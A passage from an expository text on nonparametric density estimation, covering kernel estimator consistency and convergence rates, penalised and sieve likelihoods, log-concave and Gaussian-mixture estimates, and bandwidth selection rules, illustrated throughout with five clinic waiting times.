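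If h stays fixed, the estimate converges to the wrong density. For a normal density with variance 1 and normal bumps with h = 0.5, the estimate approaches a normal density with variance 1.25, and the L1 error levels off at about 0.11. Devroye (1987), in *A Course in Density Estimation*, shows that the error never reaches zero for any density, because blurring by a fixed amount always changes the density.

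A simple example shows why n hᵈ must grow. Suppose waiting times are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes and each observation gets a box of width 1/n. The n boxes have a combined length of 1 minute, whether n is a hundred or a million, so they cover at most 10% of the range. The L1 error stays at about 1.81, close to its maximum of 2.

If the boxes are a hundred times wider, at 100/n, each point lies under ten boxes on average, but the actual number varies from place to place as much with a million observations as with ten thousand. So the L1 error stalls at about 0.25. It will go to zero only if the average number of boxes over a point grows without limit.

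With h = 1/n, the estimate fails to converge in L1 distance, but the estimated probability of any fixed interval still converges to the truth, as it does for the empirical distribution. *Weak convergence of densities* (2026) gives a condition under which this weaker convergence implies convergence in L1: a sufficiently small shift must change every density in the sequence by only a small amount in L1 distance. Boxes of width 1/n violate this condition, because a shift of 1/n moves each box completely off its old position, and 1/n becomes arbitrarily small as n grows.

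Devroye and Györfi give a short proof that the two conditions are sufficient. They split the L1 error into the distance from the true density to its blurred version and the distance from the blurred version to the estimate. To bound the first distance, they approximate the true density by a continuous one that is zero outside a bounded region. A small blur hardly changes this continuous density, and blurring two densities with the same kernel never increases the L1 distance between them, so a small blur can't change the true density much either. To bound the second, they use the fact that the estimate's average absolute deviation at a point is at most its standard deviation, which is of order 1/√(n hᵈ).

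Devroye's theorem also implies that, for any error ε > 0, the probability that the L1 distance exceeds ε is at most exp(−rn) for some positive r once n is large enough. His proof in the 1987 book divides space into cubes whose sides are a fixed fraction of h, and compares the share of observations in each cube with the cube's true probability. For k cubes, the probability that the absolute differences add up to ε or more is at most 2^(k+1) exp(−nε²/2). A region of fixed size contains on the order of 1/hᵈ cubes, which is small compared with n precisely when n hᵈ goes to infinity. The exponential then outweighs the power of 2.

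Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *The L1 Convergence of Kernel Density Estimates*, had already found conditions for convergence that don't require a continuous density. The 1983 theorem added that when the bandwidth depends only on n, a kernel estimate that converges for even one density converges for all of them. A bandwidth sequence that works for bell curves therefore also works for densities with jumps.

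Other kinds of convergence require the bandwidth to shrink slightly more slowly. According to Devroye and Penrod, n hᵈ must outgrow log log n for the estimate to converge almost surely at almost every point, at least for bandwidth sequences that behave regularly. If n hᵈ outgrows log n, the largest error anywhere goes to zero, provided the density is uniformly continuous. The n^(−1/5) rule easily meets all these growth conditions.

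### Consistent, but possibly slow

Consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. Devroye and Györfi report that, for any sample size, there are densities for which even the best bandwidth leaves an expected L1 error as close to 2 as one likes. Also, for any sequence that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a single density whose error stays above that sequence once n is large enough. So although the estimate converges without any smoothness assumption, the rate n^(−4/(d+4)) depends on one.

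If the density has a jump, as when waiting times start abruptly at zero, the error falls more slowly as the sample grows. Van Es shows that at the jump the average estimate tends to the midpoint between the densities on the two sides, and the bias is substantial over a strip whose width is proportional to h. In one dimension this adds a squared error of order h. Balancing it against 1/(nh) gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/2) and an error of the same order. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 100 times as much data, instead of the 18 times needed for a smooth density.

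Squared error tends to hide errors in heavy tails, because squaring makes small errors count for very little and a long tail can contain many of them. Devroye and Penrod point out that within the class of densities for which the squared-error formula holds, the L1 error can still fall arbitrarily slowly. For the Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), Devroye and Györfi find that the bandwidth with the smallest squared error is too narrow for L1, and that the ratio of its L1 error to the best possible grows without limit as n increases. They had argued for L1 in their book *Nonparametric density estimation* (1985).

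In one dimension with a non-negative kernel, the expected L1 error can't fall below about 0.86 n^(−2/5) in large samples, whatever the density and the bandwidth. An expected error of 0.01 therefore requires at least about 69,000 observations, and Devroye gives a round figure of at least 100,000 in the 1987 book. He calls the sample sizes that kernel estimates require "nearly unacceptable" and expects methods designed for particular classes of density to do better.

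Rosenblatt ended the 1956 paper by asking whether some other estimate could reach a squared error of order 1/n, the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters. Later work came close by using kernels of higher order. A kernel of order v, for which the first v − 1 terms of the bias cancel, has a squared error of order n^(−2v/(2v+d)) if the density is smooth enough. The ordinary symmetric kernel has v = 2. In one dimension, v = 4 improves the exponent from 4/5 to 8/9, and a larger v brings it closer to 1. But any kernel with v above 2 must take negative values somewhere, so the estimated density can be negative too. We can then no longer sample by adding noise to a training point, because the noise would need negative probabilities.

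### What each extra dimension costs

The rate n^(−4/(d+4)) gets slower as the dimension d increases. Cutting the squared error tenfold takes a sample 10^((d+4)/4) times as large. With a histogram, whose error is of order n^(−2/(d+2)) according to *Kernel Density Estimation Bias under Minimal Assumptions*, it takes a sample 10^((d+2)/2) times as large.

| Dimension d | Extra data for a tenfold cut, kernel estimate | Extra data for a tenfold cut, histogram |
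|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 3,200 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 | 10²⁶ times | 10⁵¹ times |

Volume explains these numbers. Halving h divides the squared bias by 16 in any dimension, but it also divides the volume of each bump by 2ᵈ. In ten dimensions, keeping the same number of observations under each bump therefore requires 1,024 times as many observations in total. Reducing the variance by a factor of 16 as well requires 16,384 times as many.

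The consistency condition still holds in high dimensions, but it becomes almost meaningless in practice. If h = n^(−1/(d+4)), then n hᵈ = n^(4/(d+4)), which goes to infinity for every fixed d. With 10,000 observations, n hᵈ is about 1,600 in one dimension, 14 in ten dimensions and 1.4 in a hundred. Raising it to 10 in a hundred dimensions would require 10²⁶ observations.

For an image made of a million numbers, cutting the error tenfold requires multiplying the sample size by 10 to the power 250,001. These figures assume that the density is smooth and has no other structure an estimator could use, and they apply once the sample size n is already large for the given dimension d. Biroli and Mézard note that most of the statistical literature keeps d fixed while n grows, whereas their own analysis lets both grow together.

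## Restricting the likelihood by penalties, sieves and shape, from 1971

Kernel estimation does not use maximum likelihood. From 1971, other statisticians kept maximum likelihood but prevented it from producing spikes, either by penalising them or by excluding them from the candidate distributions.

### A penalty for roughness

I. J. Good and R. A. Gaskins proposed in 1971 to subtract a measure of roughness from the log-likelihood and maximise

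Σ log f(xᵢ) − α ∫ f′(x)²/f(x) dx,

where α is a positive number that the user chooses. The integral is large when the density is steep compared with its height. For a normal curve with standard deviation s it equals 1/s², and an equal mixture of well-separated normal bumps of that width has the same value. Halving the width of every bump adds 0.69 to the log-density at each observation but multiplies the penalty by four. Below a certain width, further narrowing therefore always lowers the total. Boxes are ruled out completely, because their vertical sides make the penalty infinite.

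If we write α as nh²/4, h behaves much like a bandwidth, and the best standard deviation for well-separated normal bumps is h/√2. With h = 1 and the five waiting times, the fitted normal curve has a log-likelihood of −12.3 and a penalty of 0.16. Five normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.01 minutes have a log-likelihood of 10.4 and a penalty of 12,500.

Good and Gaskins did not show that any density maximises the penalised likelihood. De Montricher and colleagues proved this in 1975, working with the square root of the density, u = √f, which turns the penalty into 4α ∫ u′(x)² dx. At any point, u is at most a constant times a norm that combines the size of u with the size of its slope. As that norm grows, the likelihood rises no faster than a power of it, while the penalty multiplies the likelihood by a factor that shrinks exponentially. Candidates with high penalised likelihood therefore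 stay within a bounded set, and a sequence of them approaching the highest possible value has a limit that attains it. Only one density does so, because the logarithm of the penalised likelihood is strictly concave in u.

The resulting density is positive everywhere. Between neighbouring observations, u is the sum of a rising and a falling exponential. It has a corner at each observation, so the estimate still shows where the data were.

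Good and Gaskins also suggested a second penalty, which adds a multiple of ∫ u″(x)² dx. To avoid a non-negativity constraint, they proposed finding the best u without restricting its sign and then squaring it. De Montricher and colleagues showed that this shortcut works for the first penalty but fails for the second. With a single observation and only the second-derivative term, the best u dips below zero on both sides of the observation. Its square is a valid density but does not maximise the penalised likelihood.

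Statisticians had proved convergence rates by 1990, but either the rates or the conditions for them were far from the best possible. Eggermont and LaRiccia proved the optimal rate in *Optimal Convergence Rates for Good's Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Density Estimator* (1999) by comparing Good's first estimate with kernel estimates that use two-sided exponential bumps. They dropped the requirement that the area under the fitted curve be exactly 1, which leaves it slightly below 1. The fitted curve then lies at every point below the kernel estimate whose bumps have scale h/√2. That kernel estimate has area 1, so the L1 distance between the two curves is the small amount by which the fitted curve's area falls short of 1.

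The penalised estimate therefore behaves like a kernel estimate. With h of order n^(−1/5), its L1 error is of order n^(−2/5) if the true density has an integrable second derivative, a finite roughness penalty and a finite moment of some order above 1. It is consistent in L1 under the kernel conditions h → 0 and nh → ∞ for every density whose square root has a finite integral, which excludes the Cauchy density. In simulations, Eggermont and LaRiccia found the two kinds of estimate mostly indistinguishable. Both require the user to choose h, but a kernel estimate is easier to compute when the observations contain no measurement error, so they recommended the penalty mainly for problems with measurement error.

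### Candidate sets that grow with the sample

Ulf Grenander's method of sieves maximises the likelihood over a restricted set of densities, called a sieve, and enlarges the set as the sample size n grows. The sets must eventually contain close approximations to any density, but they must grow slowly enough that the density with the highest likelihood doesn't turn into spikes. The histogram is the simplest case, and it is consistent in L1 if the bin width shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/n.

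Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang developed the theory in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves* (1982). One of their examples is the convolution sieve, which contains every density made by blurring a distribution with a normal curve of standard deviation h. The kernel estimate belongs to this sieve because it is the blurred empirical distribution, but it is usually not the member with the highest likelihood. That member is a mixture of normal curves whose centres and weights depend on the data. It has at most n curves because the likelihood depends only on the n numbers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ).

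With h = 1, the best mixture for the five waiting times has three components, centred at about 1.0, 3.8 and 8.0 minutes, with weights of 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20. Its log-likelihood is −10.2, compared with −10.5 for the kernel estimate of the same width. One curve near 1.0 fits the observations at 0, 1 and 2 better than three separate curves would.

Walter and Blum (1984), in *A Simple Solution to a Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation Problem*, instead used two-sided exponential bumps, for which the best centres always lie exactly on observations. They showed that this sieve includes two other approaches to the problem, and gave an explicit solution for certain widths.

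Penalties and sieves are two forms of the same problem. Let R(f) be the roughness integral, and let f̂, with roughness c, maximise the log-likelihood minus αR(f). Any density with a higher log-likelihood than f̂ must be rougher, since otherwise it would also have a higher penalised score. So f̂ is the most likely density in the sieve of all densities with roughness at most c. Conversely, α is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint R(f) ≤ c, the rate at which the maximum log-likelihood rises as c increases. Letting h fall slowly as n grows corresponds to letting the sieve grow slowly. The practical difference is that someone who fixes α learns the roughness only after the fit.

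Geman and Hwang warned that a sieve must restrict the right quantity. If the width of the normal curves is free as well as their centres, n curves can be centred on the n observations, and the likelihood is then highest when the width is zero.

Using n − 1 curves of a common width prevents this, because one curve has to cover two observations, but Geman and Hwang noted that the fit is still badly undersmoothed. The best fit gives the two closest observations a shared curve and every other observation its own. If the closest pair is a distance g apart, the best width is about g/√(2n). Among 1,000 waiting times drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10 minutes, the closest pair is typically about 0.00001 minutes apart, so the best width is about 0.0000002 minutes, compared with about 0.8 minutes under the reference rule for kernel estimates.

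For one sieve of this kind, their consistency result requires the number of curves to grow more slowly than n^(1/5), which is only 10 when n is 100,000. This condition limits the growth rate but doesn't determine how many curves to use for a given sample.

### Log-concave densities

Restricting a density's shape can remove the spikes without a bandwidth. Samworth (2025), in *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints*, traces the idea to Grenander's 1956 proof that exactly one decreasing density on the positive half-line maximises the likelihood. A decreasing density is at least as high everywhere to the left of x as it is at x, so its height at x can't exceed 1/x, which rules out a tall spike in the middle of the data.

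Log-concave densities, whose logarithm is a concave function, form a more useful class that includes the normal, uniform, logistic and two-sided exponential densities. Cule and colleagues proved that, with probability one, there is a unique most likely log-concave density whenever n is at least d + 1. The class has no limit on height, but it excludes a narrow spike on top of a broad base, the shape that made the likelihood unbounded for single-peaked densities. Suppose a log-concave density had height 100 at the four-minute observation. On a log scale, the curve between the observations at 4 and 8 minutes can't fall below the straight line joining its two ends. To keep the area below 1, the density at 8 would have to be less than about 100e^(−400), so its logarithm would be below −395 there, compared with 4.6 at 4.

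The logarithm of the best density is shaped like a tent roof made of flat pieces, with a pole at each observation. The density is zero outside the smallest convex region that contains the data. For the five waiting times, the roof is a single flat piece, so the density falls exponentially from 0.247 at 0 minutes to 0.052 at 8 minutes.

| Estimate from the five waiting times | Fixed in advance | Log-likelihood | Probability of 5 to 7 minutes | Probability below 0 |
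|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted normal curve | Bell shape | −12.3 | 16% | 14% |
| Kernel estimate | Normal bumps, width 1 | −10.5 | 6% | 14% |
| Best normal mixture | Width 1 | −10.2 | 5.5% | 9% |
| Log-concave estimate | Concave logarithm | −9.9 | 15% | 0% |

The log-concave estimate fits best here and gives no probability to negative waits. But it also gives none to waits of more than 8 minutes, and five observations can't show that such waits are impossible. Samworth shows that the estimate always has the same mean as the sample and can't have a larger variance. In this example both means are 3, but the estimate's variance is 4.7 and the sample's is 8. A common correction smooths the estimate with a normal curve whose variance equals the difference. *Bandwidth-free nonparametric density estimation for grouped data* (2026) uses this smoothed version for data that record only how many observations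 fall in each range.

When the assumption holds, the estimate can be very accurate. In simulations by Cule and colleagues, it had a smaller integrated squared error at moderate and large sample sizes than a kernel estimate with the theoretically optimal bandwidth, which is unknown in practice. If the true density is uniform on an unknown interval, the expected total variation distance between the estimate and the true density is at most 4/√n, close to what one could expect from a model with a fixed number of parameters. Kernel estimates have difficulty with the uniform density because it jumps at each end.

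General guarantees are often stated in squared Hellinger distance, ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx, which runs from 0 to 2. For log-concave densities in one dimension, the worst-case error is of order n^(−4/5), and no method has a better rate. In two or more dimensions it is at most of order n^(−2/(d+1)) log n, and only the logarithm could be improved. This was surprising because the usual rate for densities with two derivatives, n^(−4/(d+4)), is faster for d above 2. Samworth explains that log-concave densities can drop abruptly to zero at the edge of their support, and that this edge is hard to find. In ten dimensions, ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold cut in the error takes about 300,000 times as much data. Samworth recommends treating the estimate as a low-dimensional method.

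The assumption of log-concavity can also be false. Cauchy and lognormal densities aren't log-concave, and an equal mixture of two normal curves with variance 1 is log-concave only if their centres are at most 2 apart. If the true density has a finite mean but isn't log-concave, the estimate converges to the log-concave density closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. A clinic whose waits fall into a short group and a long group would therefore get a single-peaked estimate however many waits it recorded.

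### Mixtures of normals with a known noise width

In the stopwatch problem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the known measurement error keeps the likelihood finite, whatever the hidden distribution of true waits. The fit is the same as in the convolution sieve, except that h is now the standard deviation of the stopwatch error. If that is 1 minute, the three-component mixture above is also the most likely distribution of recorded times.

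The older theory guaranteed only that such a fit has at most n components, which allows for severe overfitting. The fit can need all n if the observations are very far apart, but in practice people saw far fewer. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020) explained why in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*. They proved that, for one-dimensional data and normal noise with standard deviation 1, the number of components is at most a constant times the squared range of the data, (x_max − x_min)². If the tails of the hidden distribution are no heavier than those of a normal curve, the range grows like √(log n). With high probability, the number of components is then at most a constant multiple of log n, a bound that only doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million.

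The proof starts from the condition for a best fit. Let φ be the normal density with standard deviation 1 and f̂ the fitted density, and define

D(θ) = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ − θ)/f̂(xᵢ).

If we move a small share of the probability to a new component centred at θ, the average log-likelihood changes at the rate D(θ) − 1. At the best fit no such move can raise the likelihood, so D is at most 1 everywhere and equals 1 at the centres of the existing components. For the waiting times, D reaches 1 near 1.0, 3.8 and 8.0 but is only 0.88 at 2.4, so adding a component there would make the fit worse. The centres are therefore peaks of D, which is a sum of n normal curves of width 1. Polyanskiy and Wu extend D to complex numbers to bound how many peaks it can have over the range of the data.

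A multiple of log n is also about the right number of components. Any mixture that meets the tail condition is so close to one with that many components that it would be hard to distinguish the two using a sample of size n, and some mixtures can't be approximated accurately enough with fewer. Polyanskiy and Wu call this self-regularisation, because maximising the likelihood gives a suitable number of components without a penalty.

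Several papers from 2026 sharpen these results. Hundrieser and Manole (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of the NPMLE for Gaussian Mixtures in Hellinger Distance*, proved that the squared Hellinger error in one dimension is of order (log n)/n under the same tail condition. No method has a better worst-case rate, and the previous bound was larger by a factor of log n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes slightly more than ten times as much data, compared with 18 times for a kernel estimate of a smooth density.

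Han, Shen and Wu (2026), in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*, extended the result on the number of fitted components to d dimensions. If the centres are confined to a known cube, the fit has at most order (log n/log log n)^d components. If the true distribution also has finitely many components, the number in the fit stays bounded as n grows. The confinement may matter, because an AI-generated manuscript they cite reports that without it the number grows logarithmically, even when the true distribution is a single normal.

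No known algorithm finds the exact maximum, so people use an approximate one. *Gaussian mixtures and non-parametric likelihoods through the lens of statistical mechanics* (Ghosh, Guntuboyina and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error when the hidden distribution lies in a bounded region. If the average log-likelihood falls short of its maximum by ε, the squared Hellinger error is at most ε plus a term of order (log n)^(d+1)/n. This term is large in high dimensions. For n = 10,000 points in d = 10 dimensions, it is about 4 million before any constant, although the squared Hellinger error cannot exceed 2. The paper also bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which earlier work had not done for the unrestricted fit.

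All these rates apply to the distribution of recorded times. The estimated distribution of true waits still consists of spikes, now at 1.0, 3.8 and 8.0 minutes. Hundrieser and Manole note that the error in estimating the hidden distribution typically falls only logarithmically with n. The spikes are still useful for correcting individual measurements. Under the three-component fit, the expected true wait for a recorded time of 2 minutes is about 1.3 minutes, because most of the waits that could have produced that recording were near 1.0.

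The fast rates depend on the assumption that the recorded density has been blurred by a known amount. Such a density is extremely smooth and can't have a jump or a peak narrower than the noise. If no measurement process fixes the width of the blur, that width is an ordinary bandwidth that the analyst has to choose.

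## Letting the data choose the bandwidth, from 1974

The best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the true density, which is unknown, so any practical rule has to work from the sample alone. Treating h as one more parameter and maximising the likelihood gives h = 0, as it did with the boxes, because every observation sits under the peak of its own bump. For waiting times of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes and normal bumps, the log-likelihood is −10.5 at h = 1, −1.1 at h = 0.1 and 10.4 at h = 0.01, and every further tenfold cut in h adds about 11.5.

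### Leaving one observation out

J. D. F. Habbema, J. Hermans and K. van den Broek in 1974, and R. P. W. Duin in 1976, proposed removing the bump that causes the trouble. They score each observation by an estimate built from all the others,

f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (1/((n − 1)h)) Σ K((xᵢ − xⱼ)/h), summed over j ≠ i,

and choose the h that maximises the leave-one-out log-likelihood, Σ log f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ). Guidoum, in *Maximum-Likelihood Cross-validation for Bandwidth Selection*, documents an R function that does this. The results for the five waiting times, with normal bumps, are as follows.

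| Bandwidth h | Ordinary log-likelihood | Leave-one-out log-likelihood | Part due to the observation at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | −1149 | −800 |
| 1 | −10.5 | −21.7 | −10.3 |
| 2 | −12.0 | −14.7 | −4.9 |
| 3 | −12.7 | −13.95 | −3.8 |
| 4 | −13.4 | −14.0 | −3.4 |

Narrow bumps now score badly, because they put almost no density on the observation that was left out. The score is highest at about h = 3.3. The average leave-one-out score estimates how well the fitted density would predict a new observation. Researchers later tested neural models on held-out data to estimate the same thing.

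*Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Kernel Density Estimation* (2026) treats the leave-one-out step as essential in a likelihood-ratio test, because the ratio would otherwise be inflated. It also notes that the ordinary and leave-one-out versions of its statistic differ by an amount of order 1/(nhᵈ), which vanishes under the usual consistency condition. An observation's own bump therefore matters little at a sensible bandwidth, but becomes harmful when a search over h can reach values where nhᵈ is small.

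The last column of the table shows how much a single isolated observation can affect the choice of bandwidth. The nearest neighbour of 8 is 4 minutes away, which is 40 bandwidths when h = 0.1. The sum of the other four observations' scores is highest near h = 2, but including the score for 8 raises the best bandwidth to 3.3. Removing 8 from the data entirely would lower it to about 1.9. If the longest wait had been 16 minutes instead of 8, the best bandwidth would be about 7.0, wide enough to blur the other four waits into a single hump.

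### Long tails and repeated values

This sensitivity doesn't always disappear in large samples. Suppose the bump is a box or a parabola, so it is zero beyond a distance h from its centre. If the largest observation is more than h from its nearest neighbour, the leave-one-out estimate gives it density zero, and the whole product is zero. So the chosen h can't be smaller than the gap between the two largest observations. Eugene Schuster and Gavin Gregory pointed this out in 1981.

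If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, the gap between the two longest waits also averages 5 minutes, whether the clinic has recorded a hundred waits or a million. So the bandwidth can't go to zero, and the estimate is inconsistent. With heavier tails the gap grows as data is added. For Cauchy data it is typically proportional to the sample size n, so more data makes the estimate smoother. Van Es describes exponential tails as the borderline.

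Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye (1989), in *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics and Convergence*, turned this into a nearly exact condition for kernels of this bounded kind. They call the largest of n observations stable if its distance from some fixed sequence of numbers, one for each n, goes to zero as n grows. If the leave-one-out estimate converges to the true density in L1 distance, both the largest and the smallest observations must be stable. The converse holds for densities whose tails satisfy a monotonicity condition.

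They also proved that nh grows at least as fast as log n for any density. Leaving one observation out therefore always prevents h from shrinking too fast, and the method can be inconsistent only if h stays too large.

Normal data meet the condition, but convergence is extremely slow. For a standard normal density, the average gap between the two largest observations is about 0.3 when n is a thousand and still about 0.16 when n is a billion. Over the same range of n, the best half-width for a parabolic bump falls from 0.59 to 0.037. Broniatowski and colleagues showed that the expected L1 error falls more slowly than any power of n. Their lower bound is roughly proportional to 1/log n, so halving it requires increasing the sample from a thousand observations to a million. They concluded that the method suits only distributions confined to a bounded interval, and even there some densities give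 the same slow rate.

A normal kernel lessens the problem because it gives an isolated point a low score instead of zero. According to Van Es, Peter Hall showed in 1987 that the choice of kernel matters when the aim is a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that kernels with bounded support are unwise for that purpose.

Another remedy is to keep the tail observations as bump centres but leave them out of the score. R Documentation's *Cross-validation MLE Fitting of Kernel Density Estimator, With Variety of Kernels* offers this as an option for heavy tails. For the waiting times, this remedy gives a bandwidth of about 2 minutes, as the first four scores do.

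Scoring only the observations in an interval E rewards fits that move probability into E from outside. Hall showed in 1982 that the resulting bandwidth has the wrong order, by an amount that depends on the slope of the density at the ends of E. In 1985, J. S. Marron corrected this by subtracting n ∫ f̂(x) dx over E from the log-likelihood. The correction works because, at each point, f log g − g is largest when the estimate g equals the true density f. Marron proved that, with squared errors weighted by 1/f, the corrected bandwidth is asymptotically as good as the best possible one if the density is reasonably smooth and bounded away from zero on E. Van Es found that this optimality fails for densities with jumps.

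Rounded data cause the opposite failure. If a clinic records a thousand waits to the nearest minute, nearly every value occurs many times. When one observation is left out, the identical ones still place bumps exactly where it was. If every value is repeated, the likelihood again grows without limit as h goes to zero. A single unrepeated value prevents this when all the bumps share one width. The R manual recommends adding a small random jitter to heavily rounded data, but only if the fitted bandwidth is far too small.

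### Least-squares cross-validation

Mats Rudemo in 1982 and Adrian Bowman in 1984 proposed estimating the squared error instead of the likelihood. The integrated squared error is

∫ (f̂ − f)² dx = ∫ f̂² dx − 2 ∫ f̂ f dx + ∫ f² dx.

The last term doesn't depend on h. The first can be calculated from the sample. The integral in the middle term is the average height of f̂ at a new draw from the true density, and the leave-one-out estimates supply that average without bias. So the method minimises

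LSCV(h) = ∫ f̂(x)² dx − (2/n) Σ f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ).

Its expected value is the expected integrated squared error minus the constant ∫ f² dx, at every h.

For the waiting times, the minimum is at about h = 3.6. If the longest wait is 16 minutes instead of 8, the minimum moves down to about 2.6, while the bandwidth that maximises the leave-one-out likelihood rises to 7.0. Both criteria use the same leave-one-out densities, but the likelihood criterion adds their logarithms and the other adds the densities themselves. A density close to zero at one observation therefore adds a large negative term to the sum of logarithms but almost nothing to the sum of densities.

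Charles Stone proved a correspondingly broader guarantee in 1984. For every bounded density and a suitably smooth kernel, the integrated squared error at the chosen h, divided by the smallest error any h could give on that sample, converges to 1 as the sample grows.

The chosen bandwidth is noisy, however. *A weighted least-squares cross-validation bandwidth selector for kernel density estimation* (Tenreiro, 2017) gives its large-sample distribution. If ĥ is the chosen bandwidth and h is the one that minimises the expected error of the density estimate, the relative error ĥ/h − 1 is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation σn^(−1/10). For normal data and a normal kernel, σ is 0.339, so the standard deviation is about 21% at n = 100, 13% at n = 10,000 and 9% at n = 1,000,000. Halving the standard deviation takes 1,024 times as much data.

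In one dimension, setting h 20% above or below the optimum raises the squared error by only about 8%. However, when the density is smooth and simple, the method quite often selects a bandwidth that is much too small. A bandwidth 80% below the best one multiplies the squared error by about 4, compared with about 2.5 for one 80% above it. Tenreiro notes that the method performs very well for skewed densities or ones with several peaks. To correct the bandwidths that are too small, he multiplies the part of the criterion that depends on pairs of observations by a weight below 1, which increases the bandwidth. The ideal weight for 100 normal observations is about 0.67, and it is closer to 1 for densities that are hard to estimate. In simulations with 25 to 400 observations, this improved the results for simple densities and still performed well on difficult ones.

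Rounding can also make least-squares cross-validation choose a bandwidth h of zero. As h goes to zero with normal bumps, the first term of the criterion grows like 0.28/(nh), and every pair of equal observations subtracts about 1.03/(n²h). If the number of equal pairs exceeds roughly 27% of n, the criterion goes to minus infinity. A thousand waits recorded to the nearest minute contain tens of thousands of equal pairs.

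### Plug-in rules

The formula for the best bandwidth in one dimension is

h = (R/(κ² ψ n))^(1/5), where ψ = ∫ f″(x)² dx,

and R and κ depend only on the kernel. The normal-reference rule calculates ψ as if the density were normal. A plug-in rule estimates it from the data and puts the result into the formula.

If the density is smooth and dies away in the tails, integrating by parts twice turns ψ into the average of the fourth derivative of f at a random draw from f. An estimate of this average is

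ψ̂ = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ_g⁗(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where φ_g⁗ is the fourth derivative of a normal density with standard deviation g. The auxiliary bandwidth g has to be chosen too, which looks like the original problem over again, but the final h is less sensitive to it because of the fifth root. If ψ̂ is 10% too large, h is only about 2% too small.

Sheather and Jones (1991), in *A Reliable Data-Based Bandwidth Selection Method for Kernel Density-Estimation*, improved on an earlier rule by Byeong Park and Marron. The key change, according to Sheather and Jones, was to put back a non-random term that the earlier rule had omitted. This term comes from the pairs with i = j, so it is each observation's contribution to itself, the very thing that cross-validation removes. Here it is useful. It adds a known positive amount, 3/(√(2π) n g⁵), while smoothing with width g lowers the estimate by about ½g²|ψ₆|, where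 ψ₆ is the corresponding average of the sixth derivative. The two biases cancel when

g = (6/(√(2π) n |ψ₆|))^(1/7).

This requires a value for ψ₆. The direct version of the rule estimates ψ₆ in the same way, with a width from the normal-reference formula at the next stage up. The solve-the-equation version writes g as a function of h and solves the resulting equation for h.

When g is of order n^(−1/7), the standard deviation of ψ̂ is of order 1/(n g^(9/2)) = n^(−5/14), and so is the relative error of h. Halving that error takes about seven times as much data, compared with 1,024 times for least-squares cross-validation.

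Hall and Marron proved that no rule based on the data can converge to the best bandwidth for the particular sample at a rate faster than n^(−1/10). Plug-in rules can converge faster because they estimate the bandwidth that is best on average over all samples, which is easier to estimate because it doesn't change from sample to sample.

The table below compares the four rules on the waiting times, using the direct plug-in rule with two stages and a normal kernel.

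| Rule | h if the longest wait is 8 minutes | h if the longest wait is 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out likelihood | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Least-squares cross-validation | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Normal reference | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Direct plug-in | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Five observations are too few to show which rule is right, but the plug-in bandwidth changes less than the other three. In *A Brief Survey of Bandwidth Selection for Density Estimation*, Jones, Marron and Sheather (1996) recommended the solve-the-equation rule as the most reliable overall and called plug-in and smoothed bootstrap methods "far superior" to rules of thumb and least-squares cross-validation.

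That verdict depends on the density. Plug-in rules start from a normal curve, and Tenreiro notes that they can do badly when the true density is far from normal. Least-squares cross-validation clearly outperforms them on some of those densities. Devroye (1994) also warned that most methods based on squared error, including the solve-the-equation schemes, are prone to inconsistency. Stone's theorem applies only to bounded densities and does not cover L1 distance.

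*Towards Semiparametric Bandwidth Selectors for Kernel Density Estimators* (Hjort, 1999) offers an explanation for why the crude normal-reference rule does better than one might expect. The expected squared error depends on the true density only through the distribution of the difference between two observations. That distribution is always symmetric and usually closer to normal than the original; for example, its excess kurtosis is half as large. In effect, least-squares cross-validation averages over all the observed differences without assuming anything about their distribution, while the reference rule assumes they are normal. Hjort proposed intermediate rules that correct the normal curve with a few coefficients estimated from the data.

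### A separate width for every observation

One bandwidth for the whole sample is a compromise, because the waits at 0, 1 and 2 minutes are close together and could have narrow bumps, while the one at 8 needs a wide bump. But if each observation has its own width, narrowing a single bump can raise the ordinary likelihood without limit, as in the mixture of two normal curves. Starting from five bumps of width 1, narrowing only the one at 4 minutes to 0.001 raises the log-likelihood from −10.5 to −3.8.

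Bölat, Tindemans and Palensky (2023) proved in *Stable Training of Probabilistic Models Using the Leave-One-Out Maximum Log-Likelihood Objective* that the likelihood of such a model goes to infinity if and only if at least one width goes to zero. In practice the optimiser then stops with an infinite value, and the rest of the density can have any shape.

Leaving each observation out of its own score removes these solutions, provided that no data point is repeated. The reason is visible in the algorithm that fits the widths. Let rᵢⱼ be the share of the density at observation i that comes from bump j, with rⱼⱼ set to zero. Each step updates the width of bump j to

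hⱼ² = (1/d) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ.

This is a weighted average of squared distances to other observations, divided by the dimension, so hⱼ can't fall below the distance to the nearest neighbour divided by √d. For the waiting times, the bumps at 0, 1 and 2 must be at least 1 minute wide, the bump at 4 at least 2, and the bump at 8 at least 4.

Repeated points cause problems more easily here than with a shared bandwidth. A single pair of equal observations makes the likelihood infinite again, because a spike centred on each one can give the other unlimited density. Two points that are very close but not equal allow very narrow bumps, though not infinitely narrow ones.

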